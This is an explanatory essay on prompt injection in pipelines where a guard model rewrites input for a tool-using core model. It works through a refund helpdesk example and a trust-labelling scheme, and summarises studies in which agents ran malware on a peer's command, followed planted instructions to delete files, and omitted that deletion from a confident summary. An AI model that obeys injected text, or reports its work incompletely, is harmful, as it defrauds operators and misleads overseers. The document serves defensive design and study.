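# Prompt injection and trust boundaries in pipelines where a guard model rewrites the input

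## Guard, router and core models, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is text in an AI model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. The operator is the company that runs the system, and the user is whoever types into it. The term dates from 2022, when developers were starting to build products that combined their own instructions with text from strangers, and found that models could follow instructions in the strangers' text too. Any product built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, has this problem, which becomes more serious once the model can send e-mail, run code or move money.

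Many operators respond by putting other models in front of the one that does the work. A guard model blocks, edits or rewrites what comes in. A router decides which model answers. The core model does the task and usually holds the tools, which are software functions (look up an order, pay a refund) that a model can call. In some of these pipelines, the core model never receives the original input, which is the message or document exactly as it arrived. It receives sanitised input, which is whatever text the guard passed on instead. Whether this makes the system safe depends on how a language model handles text.

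### Instructions and data in one stream

An LLM takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and produces a continuation. Suppose a translation service puts a line asking for a French translation in front of whatever the visitor pastes, and sends both to the model. If the pasted text contains a request to do something else, the input now holds two instructions, and nothing in its format makes one a command and the other text to translate. The model may translate the request or act on it. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command, but LLMs have no separate channel for commands.

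*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) defines prompt injection in terms of tasks. The model has an original task, someone supplies a different one, and the injection succeeds if the model completes the supplied task instead of the original. The supplied task need not be harmful. In the paper's example, the original task is to summarise a book and the injected one is to write a cheesecake recipe. Prompt injection therefore differs from jailbreaking, which aims to get harmful output past a model's safety policy. A filter that looks for harmful content is unlikely to stop an injected instruction to issue a refund, because a refund is not harmful content.

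In a direct injection, the attacker writes the instruction in the user's own message. In a well-known example from 2023, a visitor told a car dealership's sales bot in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said, and it accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an e-mail or the result of a tool call. In a 2025 case that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also list, a developer asked an AI assistant to check the open issues on a GitHub project. One issue contained planted instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private code. The two types differ only in how the instruction reaches the model, so a direct injection can still be disguised as a story, a translation or an encoded string.

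### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

The software that calls a chat model sends it a list of messages, each labeled with a role: *system* or *developer* for the operator's standing instructions, *user* for what the person typed, *assistant* for the model's earlier replies, and *tool* for the results of tool calls. But the labels enter the model as tokens in the same stream as the messages. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues call them "conventions, not architectural separation".

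Any effect the labels have on a model comes from training. Developers train models to respect an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as determining which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. The system message should outrank the user, and the user should outrank a retrieved document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, puts root-level rules at the top and, below them, defaults that developers or users can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that the model should put the higher level first when two conflict. An early version of the spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked platform, developer, user and tool in that order. It also told models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs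 as information by default, not as orders, which would prevent indirect injection if models always complied.

LLMs do not always follow the instruction hierarchy. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the first training method in 2024. They generated artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them. Researchers are still producing new training data for this purpose, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the hierarchy to "no write up", a rule from classical computer security under which a low-ranked process may not write to anything ranked above it. The comparison is useful mostly because it shows what an LLM lacks. In an operating system, separate code checks every write and refuses the forbidden ones. Training an LLM only makes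 its output more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to the lower-ranked request.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues measured how often the tendency fails in 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface. Each model got a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, whether in prose, poetry, translation or riddles. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the model to reveal the code. It succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. Of the rest, 50 were still in the queue and 17 had dropped out of the study, so the study identified no models that resisted.

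The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once. It is not an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. A model that leaks once in a hundred tries counts the same as one that leaks every time. The catalogue also includes many cheap and niche models, some of them built for role-play, which may skew the figure. But the cheap models are still relevant to anyone building a pipeline, because a guard has to read every message and a cheap model is an obvious choice for that job. The researchers advise enforcing critical behaviour outside the model, with deterministic checks.

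### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 note by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in the file (SYSX)STAT, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

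In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its own licence to write in SYSX, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. No password had leaked and no code had malfunctioned. Hardy considered the obvious patches and found that none worked. The compiler could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse every file in SYSX, but someone might have a legitimate reason to write there. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user could then pass the compiler only rights the user already held.

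A core model with a refund tool is in the compiler's position. The operator gives it the power to pay, but the details of the payment come from text that a stranger may have written. The model is, if anything, more exposed than the compiler, because any sentence in its input can act as an instruction, while the compiler received the dangerous file name in one known slot. A guard model that searches the input for bad sentences is a much more sophisticated version of the check for the name (SYSX)BILL.

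### One e-mail through a guarded pipeline

For example, an online shop might use software to answer customer e-mail and pay refunds of up to £200. A customer e-mails a complaint about an order. The complaint includes a sentence addressed to the software rather than the staff, asking for £190 to go to a different account from the one that paid. The customer may have written that sentence, or it may have come in with a forwarded message or pasted note that someone else wrote. The e-mail then takes the following path.

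1. The shop's mail software receives the e-mail and hands the original input to the guard model.
2. The guard works under its own system prompt, which tells it to take out personal details, remove anything that looks like an attack and restate the request in a few lines.
3. The router reads the guard's version and picks a destination. A question about opening hours goes to a small, cheap model, and a request for money goes to the core model.
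4. The core model receives the shop's system prompt and the guard's version of the e-mail. It looks up the order, then writes a reply or issues a tool call, a structured line that names the refund function, an amount and an account.
5. Ordinary software checks that the amount is no more than £200 and makes the payment.

Only the last step applies a rule that can't be bypassed by rewording the request. That rule limits the amount but doesn't check the account, so £190 passes. Every earlier step depends on how models respond to text. Nothing at step 4 shows that the request began with a stranger unless the builder attaches a trust label, a mark kept by ordinary software that records how far to trust the source.

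Many guards only allow or block the input, without rewriting it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, built one called the "coordinator". It classifies each query, answers suspicious ones with a fixed refusal and sends the others to the core model unchanged. They reported that no attacks succeeded with the defence on, compared with 20–30% with it off. The design is a good example of this type of guard, but the result deserves little weight because the core models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, are old, the attacks came from a fixed set of 55, and a simple filter built from patterns in that set also stopped every attack.

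An injection that gets past a rewriting guard can be harder for the core model to detect than one that gets past an allow-or-block guard. If an allow-or-block guard misses the sentence about the £190, the core model receives it in its original place, in the middle of a customer's complaint and oddly addressed to a machine, so its hierarchy training may still help it resist the instruction. If a rewriting guard misses the sentence, the core model might receive a tidy line stating that the customer would like £190 paid to a new account. This rewrite keeps the request but removes the oddness that might have exposed it.

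Builders still have good reasons to choose rewriting, including cost and privacy. A complaint may arrive with a dozen quoted replies and a legal footer, and a core model that reads a four-line summary uses far fewer tokens than one that reads the whole thread. The guard still has to read all of it, so this saves money only if the guard is much cheaper per token. A guard that runs on the shop's own machines can also remove names, addresses and card numbers before anything goes to an outside provider.

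A guard may also rewrite input for security. Attackers can tune the exact wording of an injection to a particular model, and a paraphrase may break that wording before it reaches the model. In a stricter version, the dual-model pattern, a model without tools reads the hostile text and passes on only fixed values such as an order number. A guard that writes free prose is less strict because it changes the attacker's words but may still pass on their meaning.

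### A deployed case: DALL·E 3 and its successors

The best-documented rewriting pipeline is the one OpenAI used when it added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 talked with the user and wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI did this partly to improve image quality, since vague requests give dull images and GPT-4 could fill in detail, and partly to enforce policy, by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI also used classifiers to check the user's messages and the finished images. These checks were needed because testers of early versions had got round the input filters with harmless synonyms, such as "red liquid" instead of "blood".

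*Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote users' requests for images. Simon Willison, a programmer who had helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", typed one line about a posh pelican with a monocle at the Monaco Grand Prix. ChatGPT turned it into four prompts in four styles and added yachts, which he hadn't asked for. Users could read these prompts by clicking on the images. However, a leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions told it to replace references to real people silently, even if the user had asked for no changes. Willison also inspected the data behind the chat page and found that the message to the image model listed its author as "assistant", the rewriting model's label, although the request had come from a user.

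OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. These changes did not involve an attacker; a model sometimes changes a request when restating it for another model.

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that developers who called DALL·E 3 through the company's Azure cloud could not switch off the rewriting, but could see the new text in a field called `revised_prompt` in every response. In Microsoft's example, a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline grew to more than eighty words and gained a sunset and Mount Rainier. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026.

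OpenAI still uses this arrangement for its current image models, at least on one route. According to its developer guide *Image generation*, when a chat model calls the image tool through the Responses API, the chat model automatically revises the prompt, and the caller can read the revision in the same `revised_prompt` field. Developers can use a separate Image API to address the image model directly. Google disclosed less with Imagen, its earlier image model. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes rewriting that was on by default, though callers could disable it. The service returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, so callers got no record of changes to longer prompts, where changes are hardest to spot. Google shut down the Imagen service on 30 June 2026, according to the software documentation site cljdoc, and pointed developers to image generation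 with Gemini.

A loose rewrite does little harm in an image system, because the user sees the picture, notices the extra yacht and asks again. In the shop's helpdesk, a loose rewrite can lead to a bank transfer, and the core model that orders the transfer has no copy of the customer's own words to check the rewrite against.

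## Mapping who can write to the core model

Someone who has never had direct access to the shop's core model can still write to it. The guard reads the text of a forwarded note and passes a summary to the core model, which has the refund tool. To judge whether that tool is safe, a reviewer needs to know whose words can reach the core model and what they can cause. This requires a map of the pipeline and a rule for how far to trust each piece of text in it.

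### Drawing the map

1. List every component that data passes through, including those that aren't models, such as mail software, databases and the code that makes payments.
2. For each component, list everyone who can influence its input. This means anyone whose words could end up in it, which is usually more people than those who can send to it directly.
3. List what the component can read.
4. List what it can do: write text, choose a model, send an e-mail, pay money.
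5. List where its output goes.
6. Mark a trust boundary wherever data passes between parts that the operator trusts to different degrees.
7. Start from each action that could do harm and follow the data backwards until every path ends at a person.

Step 2 needs the most care because customers type the delivery notes in the shop's order database, which is easy to mistake for the shop's own data. When the core model looks up an order, it also reads the delivery note, which never went through the guard.

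The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, drew such a map for web browsers with a built-in AI agent. Its four zones are the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites that hold the user's private data, and the rest of the internet. The firm then sorted the agent's tools by the data flows they create. Some bring outside text into the chat context and some bring in private data. Others use the chat context to change the user's accounts or history, or to send requests to outside servers.

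The flows do the most damage when combined. When an agent could only read outside text, testers used a planted document to make it state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Once the agent could also send requests, they could leak the chat. Once it could also read sites where the user was logged in, they could steal data from those sites.

The helpdesk has the same combination, because its core model reads text from strangers, looks up orders and writes replies. The map therefore shows a danger besides the refund. A stranger might get the model to e-mail them another customer's address, and the £200 limit would not prevent that.

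### The labelling rule

Most components mix text from several sources, so the trust labels need a rule for mixtures. The rule is to trust an output no more than the least trusted input that influenced it, unless a stated check endorses it:

label(output) = min(label(inputs))

Endorsement means raising a label after such a check has passed. The shop could use three levels: 2 for text that its staff wrote, 1 for text that a logged-in customer typed, and 0 for text that anyone could have written. An e-mail gets 0, because a sender's address is easy to fake and a real customer may forward somebody else's words. The labels then move through the pipeline like this:

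1. The guard reads its system prompt (2) and the e-mail (0). The minimum is 0, so the sanitised input has label 0.
2. The router reads its routing rules (2) and the sanitised input (0). Its choice of model has label 0, which means a stranger can influence which model answers.
3. The core model reads its system prompt (2), the sanitised input (0) and an order record that includes a delivery note (1). Its tool call has label 0.
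4. The payment software compares the amount with the £200 limit and so endorses the amount. It doesn't check the account number, which goes to the bank with label 0.

The sanitised input is therefore as untrusted as the e-mail. The rule is based on influence, and the e-mail influenced what the guard wrote, even if the guard replaced every word. This is true even though the shop owns the guard and wrote its system prompt.

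For text that can carry instructions, the combined trust label should be the lowest of the individual labels, because an attacker needs only one way in. Averaging them would let a highly trusted system prompt offset a hostile e-mail. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) addresses the related problem of combining several trust scores for AI agents into one, using a generalised mean with an adjustable parameter *p*. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.1.

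Trail of Bits proposes a similar rule for browser agents. The browser keeps a list of every site and file that has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one site, the agent may send requests only there. If it contains two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model's output.

Such rules may be too restrictive. A browser agent with two pages in its chat could send nothing, and in the helpdesk almost everything after the first step has label 0. But a 0 needn't stop the core model from reading a complaint or drafting an answer. It means that no value from that text should trigger a payment or a disclosure until something has checked it. In the helpdesk, the values to check are the order number, the amount, the account and the reply address.

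A useful endorsement specifies the value, the check and the purpose. For example, the payment software could compare the refund account in the e-mail with the shop's record of the account that paid for the order. If they match, the software may use that account for that refund, but the rest of the e-mail stays at level 0.

A guard's verdict that a message contains no attack is weaker evidence, because the guard reached it by reading the message. Under the rule, the verdict therefore has label 0 too, and a message that misleads the guard will make the verdict wrong. If an operator still accepts the verdict as a check, the map should give the guard's measured miss rate so that a reviewer can see the evidence for the higher label.

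Ordinary software has to keep the labels outside the text, where no model can edit them. The core model doesn't see them there, so its behaviour depends on where the software puts the text in the list of messages.

### How text gains authority from its message role

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls the lowest level of its instruction hierarchy "No Authority". This level covers assistant messages, tool messages and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages.

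The spec has no message role for another model, so the authority of another model's text depends on the role the application gives it. If the core model calls a second model as a tool, the answer comes back as a tool message and has no authority. If the shop's software pastes the same answer into a user message as plain text, any instruction in it has the user's authority. The spec also requires a model that hands work to sub-agents to keep them within the limits that apply to it.

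*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, lists three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it to train its Claude models. An operator's software can put a guard model's text in either the operator's position or the user's.

Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as described. Askell and Carlsmith note that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can never cover every situation. A builder can use these documents to choose a message layout, but they don't guarantee how the model will behave.

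A common design error is to put the guard's text in the system or developer message, directly after the shop's own rules. Under the Model Spec, every instruction in the unquoted text of a developer message is a candidate for the model to follow with the developer's authority, so a stranger's request for £190 in the guard's text would have the same authority as the shop's refund policy. The error is easy to make because the text comes from the shop's own component, looks clean, and can be joined to the rules with a single template.

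Putting the guard's text in the user message as plain text is a less serious error. The customer is the user, and OpenAI allows developers to pass on a user's own instructions this way. But the e-mail may also contain text from someone the customer has never met, and the guard's summary merges that text and the customer's instructions into a single request. Under the Model Spec, models should look for where unmarked pasted text begins and ends and treat it as quoted, but the guard's rewrite may remove those boundaries.

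| Message | Wrong layout | Better layout |
|---|---|---|
| Developer message | The shop's rules, followed by the guard's summary as plain text | The shop's rules only, with a statement that the case text comes from an outsider and is information, not instructions |
| User message | A short request to deal with the case, or the guard's summary as plain text | A fixed sentence from the shop's software asking for a proposed reply, then the guard's summary as quoted data, with its source given as "customer e-mail, rewritten by guard" |

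OpenAI recommends putting quoted data in its `untrusted_text` blocks where they are available, and otherwise in JSON, XML or YAML. The software should build the JSON or XML with a standard library, which escapes special characters. Without escaping, a quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted part early, and the text after it would look as if the shop had written it.

Developers can also delegate limited authority to quoted text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant receives a customer's quoted preferences, with permission to use them for style only. The preferences include a closing phrase and an instruction to grant any discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for free shipping, the assistant should refuse but still use the closing phrase. The helpdesk could similarly let an e-mail determine the language of the reply but not where the money goes.

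Even the better layout only makes the core model less likely to obey injected instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that models go by how a text sounds rather than by its role label. In one attack, they planted fake reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, in user prompts and tool outputs. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, and almost never without the fake reasoning. The experiment didn't involve guards that rewrite, but the result is a bad sign for them, because a guard turns an angry, rambling e-mail into calm, impersonal prose that probably sounds more like the shop than like a stranger.

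### Do models obey other models more readily?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared how eighteen models responded to a harmful command from three sources. Each model controlled an agent that could run commands on a Linux machine, and the attack succeeded if the agent installed and ran malware. In the first test, the command came in the user's message. In the second, it was hidden as tiny white text in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the terminal.

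The researchers wrote six versions of the attack and ran each up to three times per model. Their headline figures count a model as vulnerable if the malware ran even once. In their detailed results, they also report how many of the 108 combinations of model and attack version worked.

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
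| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

On average, models obeyed a peer only slightly more often than a user. The difference was much larger for the models that resisted best. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware for two of the six versions from a user, one from a document and five from a peer. Llama 4 refused every version from a user or a document but obeyed four from a peer.

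Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents and apply weaker safety rules to them. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because more than the source of the command changed. The user and document versions added pressure to the command, such as orders to act immediately and not ask for confirmation, while the peer agent sent only the command. The second agent's system prompt also told it that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, so obeying them was arguably its job. The models may have complied because the request looked ordinary, regardless of who sent it.

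Either explanation is a problem for a pipeline with a rewriting guard, because the guard can pass on a bare request just as the first agent did here.

The researchers also tested three of the models with a more limited tool, a network test that takes an address. In the multi-agent set-up, the second agent used the address and ignored the attached command, so the attack failed with all three. The same tool did not stop the attack when the command came from a user or a document. With a file-search program that can also start other programs, all three models ran the malware in the multi-agent set-up too. What the tool can do therefore matters a great deal, and a refund function that accepts any account number is more like the file-search program than the network test.

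The eighteen models date from November 2024 to July 2025 and include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These are all old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

The closest evidence from 2026 comes from a different kind of test, which used orchestrators. These are models that assign work to other models (subagents) and act on their answers. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in 16 combinations with the software that connects the models. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal and the other three were on the user's side. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky subagent's advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. The figure was about 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one set-up and 55% in another, and 100% for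 the older Kimi K2.6.

These percentages describe a small part of the data. The risky subagent kept control despite contrary evidence in 760 of the 27,826 valid runs. In most runs there was probably no contradiction to ignore. Another model scored the runs, and its scores matched those of human experts well but not perfectly. Still, the result fits *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), which reports that models rely too much on the opinions of other models, even when those opinions contradict their own knowledge.

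Mao and colleagues also changed the identities that the orchestrator saw without changing the models themselves. When they swapped the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the identities helped most consistently. A builder should therefore be wary of introducing the guard's text to the core model as "verified by the security model". The phrase doesn't show who wrote the request, and it may make the core model more willing to carry out the request.

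### The completed map for the helpdesk

The table below applies the procedure and the labelling rule to the shop. A reviewer can copy its columns and replace the rows. The last column lists the checks that could endorse an output and shows whether the shop has them.

The checks on refunds belong in the payment software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code compare every tool call with what the authenticated user is allowed to do, and that a person approve every payment. The first recommendation takes little work. The second would remove much of the reason for automating small refunds, and OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that people who must confirm trivial steps may start to approve everything. A reasonable compromise is for the shop to automate refunds to the account that paid and require a person's approval for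 any other account.

| Component | Who can influence its input | What it can read | What it can do | Where its output goes | Output label | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail software | Anyone who knows the shop's address | Incoming e-mail | Pass messages on | Guard | 0 | None |
| Guard model | Staff, through the system prompt; anyone, through the e-mail | Original input | Write text | Router, then the chosen model | 0 | None that would endorse free text |
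| Router | Staff, through the rules; anyone, through the guard's text | Sanitised input | Choose a model | Small model or core model | 0 | Destination is on a fixed list (missing) |
| Small model | Staff; anyone, through the guard's text | Sanitised input | Write replies | Outgoing mail software | 0 | See outgoing mail |
| Order database | Staff; customers, through delivery notes | Its own records | Return records | Core model, payment software | 2 for payment records, 1 for delivery notes | None needed for payment records |
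| Core model | Staff; anyone, through the guard's text; customers, through delivery notes | Sanitised input, order records | Request refunds, write replies | Payment software, outgoing mail software | 0 | See payment software and outgoing mail |
| Payment software | Anyone, through the core model's tool call | Tool call, payment records | Pay up to £200 | Bank | Amount endorsed up to £200; account 0 | Amount is within £200 (in place); amount is no more than the order cost (missing); account is the one that paid, or a person approves (missing) |
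| Outgoing mail software | Anyone, through a model's reply | Reply, order records | Send e-mail | Customer | 0 | Any order details go only to the address on that order (missing) |

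## How a guard model passes on manipulated instructions

For each case, the helpdesk's core model receives only the order record and the text the guard wrote. That text can mislead it in five ways, some of which can happen without an attacker. To tell them apart afterwards, the shop has to store the original e-mail, the guard's output and any tool call together, because most of the signs can be seen only by comparing them.

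### The guard misses an instruction

Some attacks will get past any guard that has to interpret language. When the guard also rewrites the input, an injected sentence that it misses appears more trustworthy, because it is now part of text that the guard has supposedly checked. If the shop's software labels the guard's output "checked customer request", the request for £190 reaches the core model with that label.

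Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this pattern "semantic laundering". A weakly supported claim passes through an interface that the system trusts and is then treated as well supported, although nothing along the way gave a new reason to believe it. A new reason would be a fresh observation or an independently validated inference rule. A database query's result can count as evidence because the query observes the world, but a language model's output can't, however good the model is, because the model generates claims. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and applies to systems that accept a model's output as an observation. The shop can avoid doing this by leaving the guard's text at trust label 0.

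*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines semantic laundering through labels. A text *t* carries a set of restrictions T(*t*), such as a confidentiality marking, and a model turns it into a new text φ(*t*) by summarising, paraphrasing or translating. Laundering occurs when

T(φ(*t*)) ⊂ T(*t*)

that is, when the new text carries fewer restrictions than the old one although the meaning has survived. In the paper's example, a note about a critical bug in "Project Titan" becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites. A system that recognises confidential text by the project's name would find nothing left to protect. The same would happen to a second filter behind the helpdesk's guard if it searched for suspicious phrases, because the guard may have tidied them away and kept the request.

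In the helpdesk, this failure looks like correct operation. The guard removes the customer's name and the legal footer, reports that it found no attack, and passes on the complaint with the sentence about the new account intact. The logs then show a clean verdict next to a sentence in the guard's output that asks for an action and closely matches one in the e-mail. Simple text comparison will find such pairs, though many of them will be legitimate requests. A clearer sign is a trust label that rises between the guard and the core model when the log records no check that raised it.

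### The guard obeys the instruction

The guard is a language model too, so an injection can work on it. A guard without tools can't pay anyone itself, but it can still cause a payment because the core model relies on what it writes. If the e-mail persuades the guard to record a decision that nobody made, the core model may read "customer is approved for a £190 refund", followed by an account number. The core model sees a plain statement from the shop's own component, and its job is to pay approved refunds. Its hierarchy training is unlikely to help, because the stranger's instruction is gone and the text contains no order that conflicts with the shop's rules.

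Mao and colleagues recorded a run that shows how little of this may be visible afterwards. A user asked an orchestrator for advice on Python from a local web page, which also contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. Another, assigned to verify the result, fetched the page itself, confirmed its title, headings and topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator then gave the user a confident summary of the page that didn't mention the missing file. This was a single run, and the test gave one subagent the planted goal from the start, but that can explain only one of the two deletions. A second guard that rereads the same e-mail is therefore a weak check on the first, since the same text can mislead both.

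Rewording an attack does not reliably stop it. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a paraphrasing step that lowered attack success on average but raised it for two of five models.

If the guard's output states a status that the guard had no way to check, the guard may have passed on a manipulated instruction. The shop's systems record whether a refund is approved or a customer is verified or eligible, but the guard reads only the e-mail. Software can flag the words "approved", "verified" and "eligible" in the guard's output. It will also flag accurate summaries, such as "customer says that a colleague approved the refund by phone", so someone has to check whether the guard reported a claim or stated it as fact.

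### The guard drops or changes something that matters

A guard model can change the meaning of a request through ordinary mistakes in its summary. If a customer writes that she does not want a refund, only a replacement, the summary may drop the "not". It may also turn a claim for £19.00 into one for £190. The core model can act on these mistakes as readily as on an attack.

A guard told to remove commands may also remove a harmless to-do list. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, decided against deleting every imperative sentence because some are harmless and useful. Their example is an e-mail titled "TODOs for the week" in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks for testing agents. They instead gave their filter the user's task along with the data, so that it could keep the sentences that belonged to the task.

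That solution suits a helpdesk less well, because the customer's e-mail is both the task and the data. AgentDojo keeps them apart, with a trusted user setting the task and a stranger having written the data. "Cancel the first order, keep the second and send me an invoice" consists entirely of commands, and it is what the shop needs to know. A guard model can't distinguish it by grammar from a request to send the money elsewhere.

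Defences can also damage text between them when each works as designed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, combined 13 defences in various orders and traced why ordinary tasks failed. In one task, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The damage took three steps:

1. One defence inserted markers into the title to show that it came from outside.
2. A second defence, which ignored very short strings, now found the title long enough to examine. It took "Help" for a command and deleted it.
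3. The agent wrote " me".

In another task, a paraphraser changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations" in a message the agent had to send word for word. One combination of four defences stopped every attack in a fixed set but completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and a pipeline that fails at most tasks can block attacks for that reason alone.

For refunds, the most dangerous thing for a guard model to drop may be a caveat. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) used 40 actions that would be acceptable with authorisation and risky without it, including a $480 refund described in a support ticket. A monitor model read a short note about each action and had to approve or refuse it. One version of the note included a planning agent's claim that the action was authorised, tagged "UNVERIFIED". The other stated as fact that the action was authorised, although nobody had verified this in either case.

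The second version raised approval from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to about 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Approval hardly changed with a few other models, because they already approved nearly everything with the tag in place.

Hu then tested whether models lose the caveat when there is no attacker. Five small models that compressed notes for storage lost its meaning in 36% to 90% of their outputs, while models that wrote ordinary summaries lost it in 10% to 13%. In a full chain of summariser, compressor and monitor, the approval rate for risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor.

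A better summariser kept the wording of the caveat in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries typically stated the authorisation first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the claim.

Most of these models are small and old, and a current core model would probably judge better. The results for the compressors are more worrying, because a developer might well choose a small, cheap model as its guard. The monitors also weren't very discerning when the caveat was present, and one refused every harmless request that carried it.

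Hu also found that naming a source doesn't replace a caveat. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the note labelled the claim "requester-reported", compared with 16% when the label was "UNVERIFIED". So a line that gives the source as "customer e-mail, rewritten by guard" is useful but may not be enough. The shop's software should also state, right beside each claim, that nobody has verified it.

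In the helpdesk, a customer might write that somebody on the phone mentioned a refund but she has not received confirmation, and the guard might condense this to "refund agreed by phone". To find such cases, software can extract amounts, order numbers, account numbers and words such as "not", "unless" and "unconfirmed" from the e-mail and the guard's output, and flag whatever appears in only one of them. This works well for numbers but less well for negation, because the software would also flag a faithful summary that changes "did not arrive" to "is missing".

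### The guard and the core model read different things

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Prompt Overflow* that a guard can let an attack through because it checks a long input piece by piece while the core model processes it as a whole. Differences in text encoding or image processing can cause a similar mismatch between the two models.

In the helpdesk, the risk arises when the guard processes a long e-mail in pieces, or when the core model receives anything besides the guard's text, such as a photo of a broken kettle that the mail software forwards unchanged. A long e-mail can also cause the problem without an attack, if the guard summarises only the part that fits and the customer's request is in the rest.

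The logs should record how much text and how many attachments arrived, how much of each the guard processed, whether it processed the text whole or in pieces, and what the core model received. The software should hold the case for human review if the guard did not process all of the input or processed the text only in pieces, or if the core model received something the guard had not processed.

### The text contains no instruction

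Some attacks supply a false fact instead of an instruction, and the core model acts on that fact while doing its intended task.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CLAWSAFETY*, a set of 120 attack scenarios for personal agents with access to files and e-mail. In one comparison, they planted three alerts in a compliance dashboard and gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary work that led it to the dashboard. The alerts had the same styling and concerned the same kind of data but were worded differently.

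| What the alert did | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Told the reader to update a deployment history | Compared the alert with four sources, found too little support and left the file alone | Safe |
| Told the reader to update an incident log with a new ID | Called the alert a prompt injection, but quoted the planted ID in its warning | Partly compromised |
| Stated that a system's fingerprint did not match the live version | Accepted the claim and put it in a report to a vice-president | Compromised |

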